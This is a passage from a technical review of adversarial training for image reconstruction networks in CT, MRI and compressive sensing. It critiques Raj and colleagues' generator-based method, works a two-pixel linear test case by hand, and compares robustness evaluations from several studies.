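Penalties are less risky in classification because the attack's reward is bounded. Lee and colleagues train their generator to minimize the probability of the correct class, which can't fall below zero, plus a multiple of the perturbation's squared length. They still had to search for the right multiple, because the perturbations became very large if it was too small and vanished if it was too big. A penalty like Raj and colleagues' avoids vanishing perturbations because it is zero within the budget.

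Xiao and colleagues penalise the perturbation's unsquared length r once it exceeds a chosen bound, which avoids the confusion between ε and √ε. This works for them because their attack term stops improving as soon as the classifier outputs the desired class. It would be a poor choice for reconstruction. If f is linear, the squared error grows with r² while the penalty grows only with r, so the error exceeds the penalty for a long enough perturbation, whatever the penalty's weight.

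### Building the limit into G

A larger |λ₂| helps, but how large it must be depends on A. Raj and colleagues also trained with matrices taken from a discrete cosine transform, one of which had a condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value) of 8.9. If that matrix's largest singular value is 1, recovering the pattern it records most faintly means amplifying it 8.9 times, so |λ₂| would have to exceed 8.9² ≈ 79 times λ₁.

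A last layer that cannot exceed the perturbation budget is safer. Jiang and colleagues end their generator with the tanh function, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1, and multiply the result by the budget ε, so no pixel can change by more than ε. Baluja and Fischer apply tanh to the altered picture instead, which keeps pixel values in the valid range but does not limit the size of the change.

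Tanh limits the change to each reading separately, so it doesn't suit a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length. If a hundred readings each change by ε, the perturbation has length 10ε. Dividing the output by √100 = 10 keeps the length within ε, but then no single reading can change by more than ε/10, even when the most damaging perturbation is concentrated in a few readings.

Wang and Yu, who used tanh themselves, recommend a normalising last layer for Euclidean limits. If u is the raw output of the generator, one such layer is

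G(y) = u · min(1, ε/‖u‖)

The layer leaves u unchanged if its length is at most ε and otherwise scales it back to length ε, as PGD does after each step. This removes the penalty and its weight λ₂, and gives ε the same meaning in training and testing. When u is too long, the layer blocks only the part of the gradient that would change its length, so training can still improve its direction.

A hard limit may also make it less important to train f alone first. Wang and Yu start both networks from random weights and report that pretraining is unnecessary. Their task is different, so the comparison is loose. But the soft penalty fails to restrain G when f is random and has a high gain, so the penalty may have contributed to the divergence that Raj and colleagues describe.

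### Keeping the two networks in balance

Even with the budget secured, training can fail because each network trains against an opponent that keeps changing. Wang and Yu found that their classifier tended to overpower the generator, G, when both took one step at a time. Training then settled at a point where no small change to G increased the loss. The classifier looked robust only because G was weak, and G would have become much stronger with further training steps.

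Their remedy is to take five gradient steps on G, all on the same mini-batch, for every update of the classifier. Repeating the steps on the same images lets G learn which perturbations raise the loss for them. On digits they ran five such rounds, so G took 25 steps for each step of the classifier. Raj and colleagues' loop also updates G several times, but each of its four updates uses different images. Taking several steps on each part of 32 images would combine the two ideas.

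Training can also fail by cycling, where it repairs one weakness and reopens another. Hamm and Mehra demonstrated this with an attack that takes a single gradient step. They attacked a digit classifier, retrained it on the perturbed images and attacked the new classifier, repeating this for 80 rounds. Each classifier resisted the attack it had just trained on but not necessarily the others. At the smallest perturbation size, the second retrained classifier had an error rate under 1% on the second attack and 31% on the first.

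Jiang and colleagues attribute cycles in training to perturbations that are not the worst case. The update that reduces the error for such a perturbation δ can point in the opposite direction to the one that would reduce the true worst-case error, and repeated wrong steps can make training cycle.

To damp this motion, Wang and Yu add a term to the loss that the classifier minimises. If F(θ, φ) is the shared loss, the update of θ reduces

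F(θ, φ) + (γ/2)‖∇_φ F(θ, φ)‖²

with γ = 0.01. The gradient ∇_φ F measures how quickly a change to G could raise the loss again. Keeping it small stops θ from moving to places where the next update of G would undo the progress. At a solution where neither network can improve by a small step, the gradient is zero, so the extra term does not move that solution.

The loss F = θφ, in which one number stands for each network, shows the effect. Its solution is θ = φ = 0, but simultaneous gradient steps of size η make both numbers circle zero and drift slowly outward. Adding the extra term γθ²/2 changes the update of θ from θ − ηφ to θ − η(φ + γθ). This pull towards zero acts like friction on a pendulum, and for γ between η and 2 the path spirals inward.

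Hamm and Mehra derive the same term by having the defender account for the attacker's next gradient step. The resulting update equals the one above if γ is the attacker's step size. Wang and Yu's γ of 0.01 matches their generator's step size on digits. In Hamm and Mehra's experiments on digits at the largest perturbations, the error under a network attack was 36% with the term and 90% with plain alternating updates. The term made little difference on CIFAR-10.

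The term involves second derivatives, which are slow to compute, so Wang and Yu estimate them. They compute the gradient for θ, move φ by a tenth of its normal step, compute the gradient again and use the difference.

G can also lag behind f without any cycling. G is trained against earlier versions of f, so its perturbations may target weaknesses that f no longer has. PGD avoids this delay because it uses the gradient of the current f. Lee and colleagues note that the generator stays near its optimum if the classifier changes slowly enough. Their learning rates, 10⁻³ for the classifier and 10⁻⁶ for the generator, do not follow from this condition, although their generator also receives the current classifier's gradient, which gives it some information about each change.

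In their digit experiments, Wang and Yu cut the classifier's learning rate to a tenth of its value halfway through training and left the generator's unchanged. Jiang and colleagues also train the two networks at different speeds, a practice they borrow from GAN training.

A direct way to check whether G is strong enough is to freeze f occasionally and train a copy of G for a few hundred more steps. If the error rises sharply, G was too weak, and either f needs a lower learning rate or G needs more steps per round.

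Finally, G may ignore its input and produce nearly the same perturbation for every image, which brings back the weak objective with a shared δ. Results from classification suggest this could happen. Wang and Yu trained classifiers against generators that received the image, only random numbers, or only the class label, and the classifiers were about equally robust. With ten classes, a generator that sees only the label can produce only ten different perturbations. Wang and Yu suspect that the result is due to the generators' similar output stages. In reconstruction, one can test for this problem by giving each image the perturbation G made for another. If the error hardly changes, G is not adapting to the image.

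Wang and Yu conclude that the generator's architecture matters less than the step sizes and the number of steps. Someone setting up the method should therefore adjust those before trying different generator architectures.

### The size of G for CT

Architecture becomes a problem when there are many measurements. The five fully connected layers of 100 units used for digits have about 50,000 weights, while the six layers of 1,000 units used for portraits have about 6 million. Raj and colleagues again used six fully connected layers in their CT experiment, with measurements from 143 viewing angles and images of 512 × 512 pixels.

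The following figures are estimates. The diagonal of such an image is 724 pixels long, so a detector needs roughly 700 readings per angle to cover it. With 143 angles, that makes about 100,000 measurements. A fully connected layer with as many outputs as inputs would have 100,000² = 10 billion weights and take up 40 gigabytes at the usual four bytes per weight. Six such layers would need 240 gigabytes. Training with Adam also requires storing the gradient and two other numbers for each weight, which brings the total to almost a terabyte.

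Narrow inner layers reduce this to a practical size. With 1,000 units in each inner layer, the first and last layers have 100 million weights each and the four between them have 1 million each, or 204 million in total. Training then takes about 3.3 gigabytes for the weights, their gradients and Adam's records. But the last layer builds every perturbation by combining only 1,000 fixed patterns, while the space of possible perturbations has 100,000 independent directions. G can learn which patterns to use, but it can only produce combinations of them, a restriction PGD doesn't have.

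A G of this size could also memorise its training data. Raj and colleagues had 884 CT images for training and validation, so G had about 230,000 weights per image, more than twice the number of readings in a scan. Memorising is acceptable in itself because G only has to produce damaging perturbations for the training images, but it would be a drawback if G repeated old perturbations after f had changed.

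Convolutional layers are much smaller, because they apply the same few weights at every position. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels and a 3 × 3 window has about 37,000 weights, whatever the size of the scan. But each output depends only on nearby readings. In Lee and colleagues' generator, which has six layers with 3 × 3 windows, each output depends on a square of 13 × 13 pixels. This is a problem for sinograms, where a single point of the body traces a wave across all viewing angles, so a perturbation meant to create a false spot has to be coordinated over the whole recording.

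A generator that shrinks the sinogram and then enlarges it can connect distant readings with few weights. Jiang and colleagues tried such a design for photographs and found that it trained faster but less stably. The generator could also connect distant readings by producing an image change r and sending Ar to the reconstruction network, but this would bring back the limits of an image adversary, including its failure to account for ill-conditioning.

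The CT experiment also changes the path of the gradient. Its reconstruction network receives a filtered back-projection instead of Aᵀy. G acts on the sinogram before that step, so G's gradient has to pass back through the reconstruction network and then through the filtered back-projection. The software must therefore provide both the filtered back-projection and its transpose.

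## Checking the method on a case solvable by hand

A low training loss can mean that the reconstruction network f is robust or that the perturbation generator G is weak, and code with a wrong sign or budget can still produce plausible loss curves. It therefore helps to run the code first on a problem with a known answer. Raj and colleagues proved a theorem that gives the best reconstruction when f is a single linear layer. They present it as insight into how the method depends on the measurement matrix A, but it can also be used to test the code.

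### Assumptions

The reconstruction network is a matrix B, so f(y) = By. The images have zero mean and identity covariance, which means that every pixel averages zero, has variance one and is uncorrelated with the others. Independent Gaussian random numbers satisfy this, but photographs and scans don't. The measurements are noiseless, and the objective is the earlier one with a single perturbation δ shared by all images:

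min over B, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E [ ‖BAx − x‖² + λ‖B(Ax + δ) − x‖² ]

The singular value decomposition splits A into separate channels. In channel i, the scanner turns one image pattern into one measurement pattern, scaled by the singular value S_i. The reconstruction turns the measurement pattern back into the image pattern with gain q_i, which equals 1/S_i for an exact inverse.

### Derivation

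Expanding the second term gives ‖(BA − I)x‖², ‖Bδ‖² and a cross term that is linear in x. Because δ is the same for every image and the images average zero, the cross term vanishes on average. Identity covariance turns the average of ‖(BA − I)x‖² into the sum of the squared entries of BA − I, written ‖BA − I‖_F². The objective is now

(1 + λ)‖BA − I‖_F² + λ‖Bδ‖²

The adversary affects only the last term. Its best move is to put the whole budget into the channel with the largest gain t, which makes ‖Bδ‖² equal to ε²t². Dividing by 1 + λ leaves

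‖BA − I‖_F² + ht², with h = λε²/(1 + λ)

B could also mix channels, sending the measurement pattern of one to the image pattern of another. Mixing adds nonzero entries to BA − I, and removing it never raises the largest gain, so the best B has none. Apart from a constant for the null space, what remains to minimise is

Σ (1 − q_i S_i)² + ht², with every q_i ≤ t

For a fixed cap t, each channel should come as close to exact inversion as the cap allows, so q_i = min(1/S_i, t). Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero then gives the best cap:

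t = Σ S_i / (Σ S_i² + h)

Both sums run over the clipped channels only, meaning those where 1/S_i exceeds t. Since t depends on which channels are clipped, the calculation goes step by step:

1. Clip only the weakest channel and compute t.
2. Compare t with 1/S for the next weakest channel. If t is smaller, clip that channel too and recompute t.
3. Repeat step 2 until t is at least 1/S for the next channel, or no channels remain.

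With any positive h, the weakest channel is always clipped, because S/(S² + h) is less than 1/S.

### A two-pixel example

The earlier matrix A = diag(1, 0.1), with λ = 1 and ε = 0.2, gives h = 0.02. Clipping only the faint channel gives t = 0.1/(0.01 + 0.02) = 3.33. The other channel needs a gain of only 1, which is below t, so the calculation stops there.

The weak gain therefore falls from 10 to 3.33, and a perturbation of length 0.2 in that channel causes an error of 0.67 instead of 2.0. But the network now recovers only a third of the faint pixel's value from clean measurements, and the clean squared error rises from 0 to (1 − 0.333)² = 0.44. The objective falls from 4 to 2 × 0.44 + 0.44 = 1.33.

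Other budgets give further values to test against:

| ε | Strong gain | Weak gain | Amplified perturbation | Clean squared error | Objective | Objective of exact inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 8.89 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6.67 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 1.78 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 1.87 | 25 |

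To run the test, replace f with one linear layer without a bias and G with a single trainable vector, rescaled to length ε whenever it is longer. The soft penalty is too weak for this test. Draw the images from a standard Gaussian distribution, then subtract their sample mean and rescale them so that their sample covariance is exactly the identity. After training, compare the singular values of B with the predicted gains. At ε = 0.2, several common mistakes lead to recognisable wrong answers:

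| Strong gain | Weak gain | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | The perturbation is zero, or the adversary reduces the error instead of raising it |
| 0.99 | 9.90 | The code adds the perturbation to the image instead of the measurements |
| 1 | 2 | The loss for f lacks the clean term |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | The code limits the length to √ε instead of ε |

It is best to start with a case where only one channel is clipped. When several channels share the largest gain, the adversary can attack any of them equally well. The network f then lowers the gain of the attacked channel, δ moves to another channel, and the gains oscillate around the solution without converging. Lowering the learning rate or averaging the gains over many steps makes it possible to compare them with the solution found by hand.

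### What robustness costs

The loss of accuracy depends on the ratio r = h/S². With one clipped channel, the gain is the exact inverse divided by 1 + r, and the clean squared error is (r/(1 + r))². In the example r is 2, but it drops to 0.03 if the scanner records the second pixel with strength 0.8 instead of 0.1. The gain is then 1.21, close to the exact inverse of 1.25, and the clean squared error is 0.0009. The trade-off is this small because the exact inverse barely amplifies the perturbation.

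Raj and colleagues describe this as the difference between well-conditioned and ill-conditioned matrices. However, the outcome depends on how strong the weakest channels are relative to the budget ε, not on the condition number alone. For example, the matrix diag(0.1, 0.1) has a condition number of 1, the best possible, but at ε = 0.2 the best gains are 5 instead of 10 and the clean squared error is 0.5.

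The number of weak channels matters as well. If k channels all have strength s, the best gain is

(1/s) / (1 + h/(ks²))

so more channels mean less shrinking. The adversary can spend its whole budget on only one channel at a time, while f would have to give up accuracy in all of them. With 100 channels of strength 2.8, roughly the average for the random matrix used on digits, and with ε = 2 and λ = 1, the gains fall by only 0.3%. The real matrix has some weaker channels, which would lose more.

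Identity covariance also makes every channel equally valuable, which is unrealistic for pictures. Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, use the same clipped gains in a proof, with each channel weighted by its average squared strength p_i in the training images. If the channels are uncorrelated and average zero, the best cap becomes

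t = Σ p_i S_i / (Σ p_i S_i² + h)

Suppressing a channel that varies little between images adds little to the average reconstruction error. If the faint pixel in the example has variance 0.1 instead of 1, the best weak gain drops from 3.33 to 0.99. This is a concern for medical images, where a rare feature may contribute little to the average variance and still matter for the diagnosis.

### Where the printed formula fails

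For the two-pixel matrix diag(1, a) with λ = 1, Raj and colleagues print a strong gain of 1 and a weak gain of

a/(a² + 0.5ε²)

This assumes that only the faint channel is clipped. The assumption holds if the result is at least 1, which requires

a ≥ a² + 0.5ε²

At ε = 0.2, that covers values of a from about 0.02 to 0.98. Below this range, the formula makes the weak gain smaller than the strong one. The adversary then attacks the strong channel, so reducing the weak gain further lowers accuracy without adding protection.

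With a = 0.01 and ε = 0.2, the printed formula gives a weak gain of 0.01/0.0201 = 0.50. The step-by-step calculation clips both channels:

t = 1.01/(1.0001 + 0.02) = 0.99

The objective is 2.00 when both gains are 0.99 and 2.02 with the gains from the printed formula. The difference is small, and the exact inverse is far worse than either, with an objective of 400. But a correct implementation will converge to gains of 0.99, and someone who trusts the printed formula would look for a bug that isn't there.

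The mistake is in the example. The theorem itself allows several channels to share the largest gain but gives no rule for finding how many, so an implementation needs the three steps above. The paper also uses the example to discuss what happens as *a* approaches zero, but for any fixed ε the formula fails before *a* reaches zero.

### The published numerical check

Raj and colleagues compared the theorem with a trained linear network. They drew 50,000 signals in 20 dimensions from a standard Gaussian distribution and measured each with a random 10 × 20 matrix. Such a matrix is well-conditioned, so they replaced two of its ten singular values with 0.001 and 0.0001. They then trained one linear layer with λ = 1, ε = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.001 and momentum of 0.9.

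The trained matrix differed from the theoretical one by 0.024 of its size, measured by the sum of squared entries, and by 0.034 measured by the largest gain. The condition number was 19.23 for the theoretical matrix and 19.31 for the trained one. The ratio of their clean reconstruction errors was 0.99936. Raj and colleagues conclude that training converges to the theoretical solution.

The ratio of clean errors is weak evidence. Ten of the 20 dimensions lie in the null space and the two altered channels are almost lost, so these twelve dimensions dominate the error whatever the network does. Even a network that ignored both altered channels would have a ratio of about 0.9998. The relative difference of 0.024 is more informative because it compares the matrices directly.

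The condition numbers do not fit the theorem. With the printed settings, h is 0.005. Clipping only the two altered channels gives

t = 0.0011/0.005 = 0.22

The unaltered singular values lie roughly between 0.4 and 2.4, so their inverse gains all exceed 0.22 and at least one more channel must be clipped. The cap then rises to just below the inverse of the smallest unaltered singular value. The condition number of B must therefore be smaller than that of the original random matrix, and should be roughly 3 to 5.

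A condition number near 19 would be very unusual for a random matrix of this size. *Condition Numbers of Gaussian Random Matrices* (Chen and Dongarra, 2008) proves a bound that implies at most about 0.1% of such matrices have a condition number above 20. The close match between 19.23 and 19.31 is therefore hard to interpret, and anyone repeating the experiment would do better to recompute the theoretical matrix than to aim for the printed number.

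Such small singular values also make training slow. In the channel with strength 0.0001, the slope of the objective with respect to the gain is about 0.0004. With the published learning rate and momentum, the gain rises by about 0.000004 per step, so raising it by 1 takes about 250,000 steps. If a run stops earlier, the loss looks converged but the gain is still close to its random starting value. Setting the weak singular value to about 0.1 tests the same mechanism much faster.

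### When the perturbation depends on the image

The proof relies on a shared δ, because the cross term vanishes only when δ is the same for every image. Raj and colleagues describe the adversary in the linear experiment as a learned generator in their introduction, but the objective they give for it maximises over a single δ. A generator that adapts to each image leads to a different solution.

In the two-pixel example, the theorem's solution is an f that returns a third of the faint pixel's true value, so it underestimates bright pixels and overestimates dark ones. Its average squared error is 0.89 under a shared perturbation. A generator that receives y can match the perturbation to the sign of the faint pixel, which raises the average to 1.60 for Gaussian images.

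Against this stronger adversary, the best weak gain for Gaussian images is about 1.44 instead of 3.33. This provides a second test. Once the constant vector gives 3.33, switching to a generator that receives the measurements should lower the weak gain to about 1.44. If it stays near 3.33, G is probably not using its input. The objective changes little between these gains, from 1.94 at 1.44 to 2.04 at 3.33, so the gain is a much more sensitive measure than the loss.

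This small case is easy to solve because the adversary attacks only one channel. Burger and colleagues and *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (2021) report no closed form for the general problem, where each image has its own worst case, even when f is linear. Training with random noise has a simple solution, but Krainovic and colleagues show that this solution shrinks every channel smoothly instead of clipping the weakest ones.

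### Nonlinear networks

Raj and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not extend easily to nonlinear networks. A matrix has the same gain for every image, so one number per channel describes its robustness completely. A deep network can amplify a pattern strongly in one image and weakly in another, so it may be stable around the training images but unstable elsewhere. Passing the linear test therefore shows that the losses, signs and budget are right, but not that a deep G is strong enough to find the weaknesses of a deep f.

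The linear case also does not test for hallucination. With identity covariance, the measurements contain no information about the null-space part of the image, so the best B leaves that part at zero, whereas a deep network fills it in.

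## Testing the trained network

The linear check cannot show how robust a deep network is, so the trained reconstruction network f needs a test of its own. Raj and colleagues freeze f after training and, for each test image x, search for the perturbation that does the most damage:

Δ(x, ε) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(Ax + δ) − x‖²

The average of Δ over N test images estimates the worst-case error at that budget:

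ρ̂(ε) = (1/N) Σ Δ(xᵢ, ε)

A lower value means a more robust network. The search uses projected gradients with momentum, so each step also follows a running average of earlier gradients. Unlike training, the test needs this search only once per image and budget, which keeps the computation manageable, though still large. With 50 images, seven budgets, six starting points and 250 steps, the test requires 525,000 forward and backward passes through f.

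### Running the test

1. Put f into the mode used after training, with dropout off and batch normalisation fixed.
2. Choose a range of budgets from zero to well above the training value, and express each as a fraction of the length of Ax.
3. For each image and budget, run the search from several random starting points and keep the most harmful perturbation.
4. Average the resulting errors over the images and plot them against ε, next to the errors under random noise of the same length.

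Budgets above the training value matter because a network can do well at its training budget and badly just beyond it.

The network f was trained to resist the perturbation generator G, so a low error on G's perturbations may only mean that G is weak, as with Wang and Yu's classifiers. Testing with G would also distort comparisons between training methods, because a generator trained against one network does not target the weaknesses of the others. G takes much less computation than the search, since it needs only one pass per image, and its output is still useful as an extra starting point for the search.

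### Signs of a weak search

The error caused by any perturbation within the budget is a lower bound on the worst-case error. A search that misses the worst perturbation therefore makes f look more robust than it is. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) warn in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* that a search may find the worst case for one reconstruction method and miss it for another, so they do not rank methods whose error curves are close together.

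Running the search for too few steps is the easiest fault to detect. If doubling the number of steps noticeably raises the average error, the search had not finished. Genzel and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 steps against their networks, depending on the problem.

A single starting point can leave the search at a poor local maximum. If different starts give very different errors for the same image, the test needs more of them. Genzel and colleagues used 100 or 200 starts for small problems and nine for large images. Darestani and colleagues maximise the distance between the clean and the perturbed reconstruction. A search with this objective never moves if it starts at δ = 0, because the two reconstructions are identical there and the gradient is exactly zero.

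Hidden gradients are harder to notice. A layer that rounds its output has zero gradient almost everywhere, and a layer that clips pixel values has zero gradient for the clipped pixels. The search then stalls even though harmful perturbations exist. Signs of this are that random noise does more damage than the perturbations the search finds, or that perturbations found for another network do more damage than those found for f. To confirm it, one can change δ slightly in a random direction and compare the actual change in error with the change the gradient predicts. If they disagree, one can run the search on a copy of f without that layer and apply the resulting perturbation to the original.

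The error curve also provides a check on the search for worst-case perturbations. A larger budget ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the true worst-case error cannot fall as ε rises. If the measured error falls, the search missed the worst case at the larger budget. Starting each search from the perturbation found at the previous budget prevents these drops, but it can also hide a failed search.

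Running the search on networks with known weaknesses also helps. For the two-pixel matrix with its exact inverse, the search should return a squared error of 4 at ε = 0.2. Genzel and colleagues showed that their search could expose a fragile deep network. They trained an iterative network on noiseless measurements of digits, and its error rose sharply at a perturbation of about 15% of the measurement norm.

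### Gradients through filtered back-projection

CT adds a step that is easy to get wrong. Raj and colleagues used FBPConvNet, a published network that improves a filtered back-projection. If N is the neural network and R the filtered back-projection, then

f(y) = N(Ry), with R = AᵀH

H is the ramp filter, which amplifies each frequency of the sinogram in proportion to that frequency. Aᵀ then spreads the filtered readings back over the image.

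As in training against G, the gradient has to pass back through both N and R, which requires the transpose of R (its adjoint, in the language of operators). Because H is its own transpose,

Rᵀ = HA

The software computes the gradient of N with respect to its input image, projects that gradient as if it were a patient in the scanner, and applies the ramp filter to the resulting sinogram.

The two-pixel matrix A = diag(1, 0.1) shows the effect of leaving out the filter H. With H = diag(1, 100), R is the exact inverse of A, diag(1, 10), and the correct backward step also multiplies the gradient by diag(1, 10). Without H, the step multiplies the gradient by diag(1, 0.1), so the search moves only a hundredth as far as it should in the faint direction, where a perturbation does the most harm.

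A quick numerical check catches the mistake. For a random sinogram y and a random image z, the inner product of Ry with z must equal the inner product of y with HAz. A small discrepancy is normal because fast GPU routines for projection and back-projection are often only approximate transposes of each other.

### Digits and portraits

Raj and colleagues compared their method with three others, using the same kind of reconstruction network throughout:

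- Ordinary training on clean measurements.
- Weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters.
- A Parseval network, a design from classification in which a penalty pushes the weight matrix of each layer towards one that never stretches distances.

The researchers chose a weight of 10⁻⁵ for the Parseval penalty by experiment. The penalty acts only on fully connected and convolutional layers, and batch normalisation can stretch distances again. The finished network may therefore have amplified changes in its input far more than the researchers intended.

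The first experiments used the random Gaussian matrices described earlier, whose condition number was close to 2 for both MNIST and CelebA. The network trained against G had the lowest worst-case error at every budget ε on both datasets. Its advantage was roughly the same at every ε, including at ε = 0.

Raj and colleagues conclude that their training makes the network more robust and also acts as "an excellent regularizer". The constant gap between the two error curves supports the second claim better than the first, because it means that a perturbation adds the same amount of squared error to both networks. The network trained against G was more accurate to begin with, but its error grew just as fast. Its lower total error is still useful in practice, but testing whether the network has become less sensitive requires subtracting the clean error first.

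The published pictures look more favourable than this. At large budgets, up to ε = 3 for digits and ε = 10 for portraits, the ordinarily trained network and the Parseval network produced strong artefacts, while the network trained against G produced much weaker ones. An artefact may be more noticeable to a viewer than its share of the squared error suggests.

For the second set of experiments, Raj and colleagues took random rows and columns from the matrix of a discrete cosine transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. The numbers of measurements stayed the same, but the condition numbers rose to 8.9 for digits and 7.9 for portraits. This time all the training methods had almost the same clean error, but the advantage of training against G increased with ε, so the method did reduce sensitivity in these experiments.

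| | Gaussian matrix | Cosine-transform matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Condition number, digits | about 2 | 8.9 |
| Condition number, portraits | about 2 | 7.9 |
| Advantage at ε = 0 | clear | almost none |
| Advantage as ε grows | roughly constant | increasing |

Raj and colleagues interpret the contrast as support for their theorem, in which an adversary matters most when A is ill-conditioned, but the results agree with the theorem only partly. It predicts that robustness lowers clean accuracy when the matrix is ill-conditioned, and they found almost no drop. It also does not explain why clean accuracy improved with the Gaussian matrix.

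The scale of the matrices may explain part of the contrast. If the cosine transform has its usual scaling, no singular value of the smaller matrix exceeds 1, while those of the Gaussian matrix for digits lie between about 1.8 and 3.8. With the smaller matrix, the measurements of a digit of length 27 would then have an average length below 10. A perturbation of length 2 would be more than 20% of that length, compared with about 7% for the Gaussian matrix, so the same ε would be a much harder test. Repeating the experiment with both matrices scaled to give measurements of equal length would separate this effect from that of the condition number.

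### Low-dose CT

The CT experiment is closer to medical practice. Raj and colleagues used 884 clinical images for training and validation and set aside 221 for testing. They simulated scans from 143 angles and used a filtered back-projection from 1,000 angles as the true image. They trained FBPConvNet once with its published settings and once against a generator, and ran the gradient search against both versions.

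The evidence is a few example images. In these, a slight perturbation causes streaks and other artefacts in the output of the normally trained network, but typically not in the output of the adversarially trained one. The paper gives no curve of worst-case error for CT, so the size of the improvement is unknown, as is any loss of accuracy on clean scans. So few examples also cannot show how well the method works on the hardest of the 221 images.

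### Missing comparisons

The most important omission is a network trained with standard adversarial training, which Raj and colleagues did not try even on the small digits. All three baselines train without perturbations, so the experiments show that training against G beats training without an adversary, but not whether G is as good as the search it replaces. Raj and colleagues also did not train a network with random noise of the same size, a comparison that would show how much of the benefit requires an adversary.

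The paper also does not report training times, so the time saved by using G is expected rather than measured. G avoids the repeated search but adds a second network, which is updated four times for every mini-batch.

The experiments do not test whether lesions stay visible, which matters for medical use. The average squared error over a whole image hardly changes when a few pixels disappear. Darestani and colleagues offer a simple test. They placed a bright square of 3 × 3 pixels at every position in a knee image, reconstructed each version and measured the error inside the square alone. All but one of the methods recovered the square badly in particular regions. The exception was an untrained network, fitted afresh to each scan, whose errors followed no clear pattern.

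They also measured the error around real injuries in 22 annotated knee images. The end-to-end variational network had the lowest error, followed by a U-Net, the untrained network and a classical method based on sparsity. The methods ranked in the same order on overall image quality. This is reassuring about ordinary scans, but they did not perturb the measurements, so the test does not show whether an adversary could hide an injury.

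Raj and colleagues tested their networks on images from the same datasets they had used for training. Switching to another scanner or body part can lower reconstruction quality even without an adversary. When Darestani and colleagues moved from one knee dataset to another, or between knees and brains, every method they tested lost a similar amount of quality, including the classical one, whose settings they had tuned on the first dataset. A low worst-case error on images like the training data therefore does not show that a network will withstand such changes.

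### Are ordinary networks fragile?

The value of a defence depends on how badly networks behave without one. Antun et al. found severe instabilities in published networks, but Genzel et al. and Darestani et al. attacked both networks and classical methods and concluded that networks are no worse.

Genzel and colleagues report the following errors as percentages of the image's length. The iterative network alternates between a U-Net and steps that bring the image closer to the measurements.

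| Problem and perturbation size | Method | Clean | Random noise | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 10% | Total variation | 15.3 | 34.2 | 50.9 |
| | U-Net | 9.8 | 12.4 | 25.1 |
| | Iterative network | 2.5 | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Simulated MRI of ellipses, 3% | Total variation | 0.4 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| | U-Net | 2.9 | 3.1 | 10.9 |
| | Iterative network | 1.5 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| Knee MRI, 2.5% | Total variation | 8.4 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
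| | U-Net | 8.2 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| | Iterative network | 7.1 | 7.2 | 9.2 |

The comparison on digits favours the networks, because total-variation minimisation treated each picture as one long row of pixels and could not use its two-dimensional structure. The ellipses give a fairer comparison because they suit total-variation minimisation well. The worst-case errors there are nearly equal. On the knee images, the networks did clearly better.

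A weak attack on the classical method, total-variation minimisation, would bias a comparison with a network in that method's favour. The method is iterative, and Genzel and colleagues had to differentiate through its iterations to obtain gradients for the attack. For the knee scans, they shortened it from 5,000 iterations to 200 during the attack. In a CT experiment, they ran 15 attack steps against it and 500 against the U-Net. These compromises do not undermine their conclusion, because a stronger attack could only have made the classical method look worse.

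Darestani and colleagues avoided differentiating through the classical algorithm by letting the image and the perturbation change together, so that the image kept fitting the perturbed measurements while moving away from the true image. They then ran the normal reconstruction on the perturbed measurements to measure the actual damage. They tested ten knee images with perturbations of up to 8% of the k-space norm. As Antun and colleagues had found, perturbations designed for the U-Net barely affected the sparsity-based method. But perturbations designed for the sparsity-based method badly degraded its reconstructions and barely affected the U-Net's.

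The two studies thus agree on the comparison, but Genzel and colleagues call the networks resilient, while Darestani and colleagues call every method vulnerable. This is partly because they tested perturbations of different sizes. Genzel and colleagues stopped at 2.5% for knees, and Darestani and colleagues went more than three times as high. Most of the energy in k-space lies in the low frequencies, so a perturbation that is small relative to the whole recording can be large relative to the part that carries fine detail.

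The pattern of measurements also affects robustness. Genzel and colleagues mostly sampled k-space along radial spokes. When they switched to the parallel lines of the fastMRI challenge, both total variation and a network became less robust and produced line-shaped artefacts, even though the lines covered more of k-space (23% instead of 17%). Darestani and colleagues used parallel lines throughout.

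A further difference lies in what each group counts as error. Genzel and colleagues measure the distance to the true image, which includes the error that was there before the attack. On knees, the U-Net's error rises from 8.2% to 9.8%, which looks harmless. But if the change caused by the perturbation is at right angles to the existing error, the two combine like the sides of a right triangle, and the reconstruction has moved by

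√(9.8² − 8.2²) ≈ 5.4%

That is about twice the size of the perturbation. By the same estimate, the total-variation image moved by about 9.9%. The distance from the clean reconstruction measures this movement directly, and Darestani and colleagues use it when they search for perturbations against networks. A thorough test includes both distances.

Genzel and colleagues also treated their networks to some extent by adding random noise to the training measurements, which made the measurements differ from the target. Public MRI data often lack this difference, because researchers compute the target from a full recording and then discard part of it to obtain the input. The remaining measurements therefore fit the target exactly, noise included. Genzel and colleagues warn that this amounts to training without noise and can make a network unstable.

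This may help explain why Buğday and colleagues found pretrained MRI networks highly fragile in 2026. For single-coil knee scans, their perturbations changed a simple reconstruction by about 1% and the U-Net's output by 17% on average. They limited the change to each k-space value separately instead of the perturbation's total length, and they measured error as the distance from the reconstruction of the unperturbed data. But an amplification of roughly 17 is far above the factor of two estimated for Genzel and colleagues' U-Net, so the error measure alone cannot explain the gap. Running the same search on both U-Nets, with the same scans and budget, would show how much of the gap comes from training.

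## Choosing between a generator and a gradient search for each image

Raj and colleagues did not compare their perturbation generator G with the gradient search it replaces, and no later direct comparison in image reconstruction is known. The best available evidence is indirect. Two papers on image classification compared the two methods, and they disagree about whether a generator like G protects a network at all.

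### Three generators with different inputs

Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers against three generators that differ in what they receive:

- The image-only generator receives the image and outputs a perturbation.
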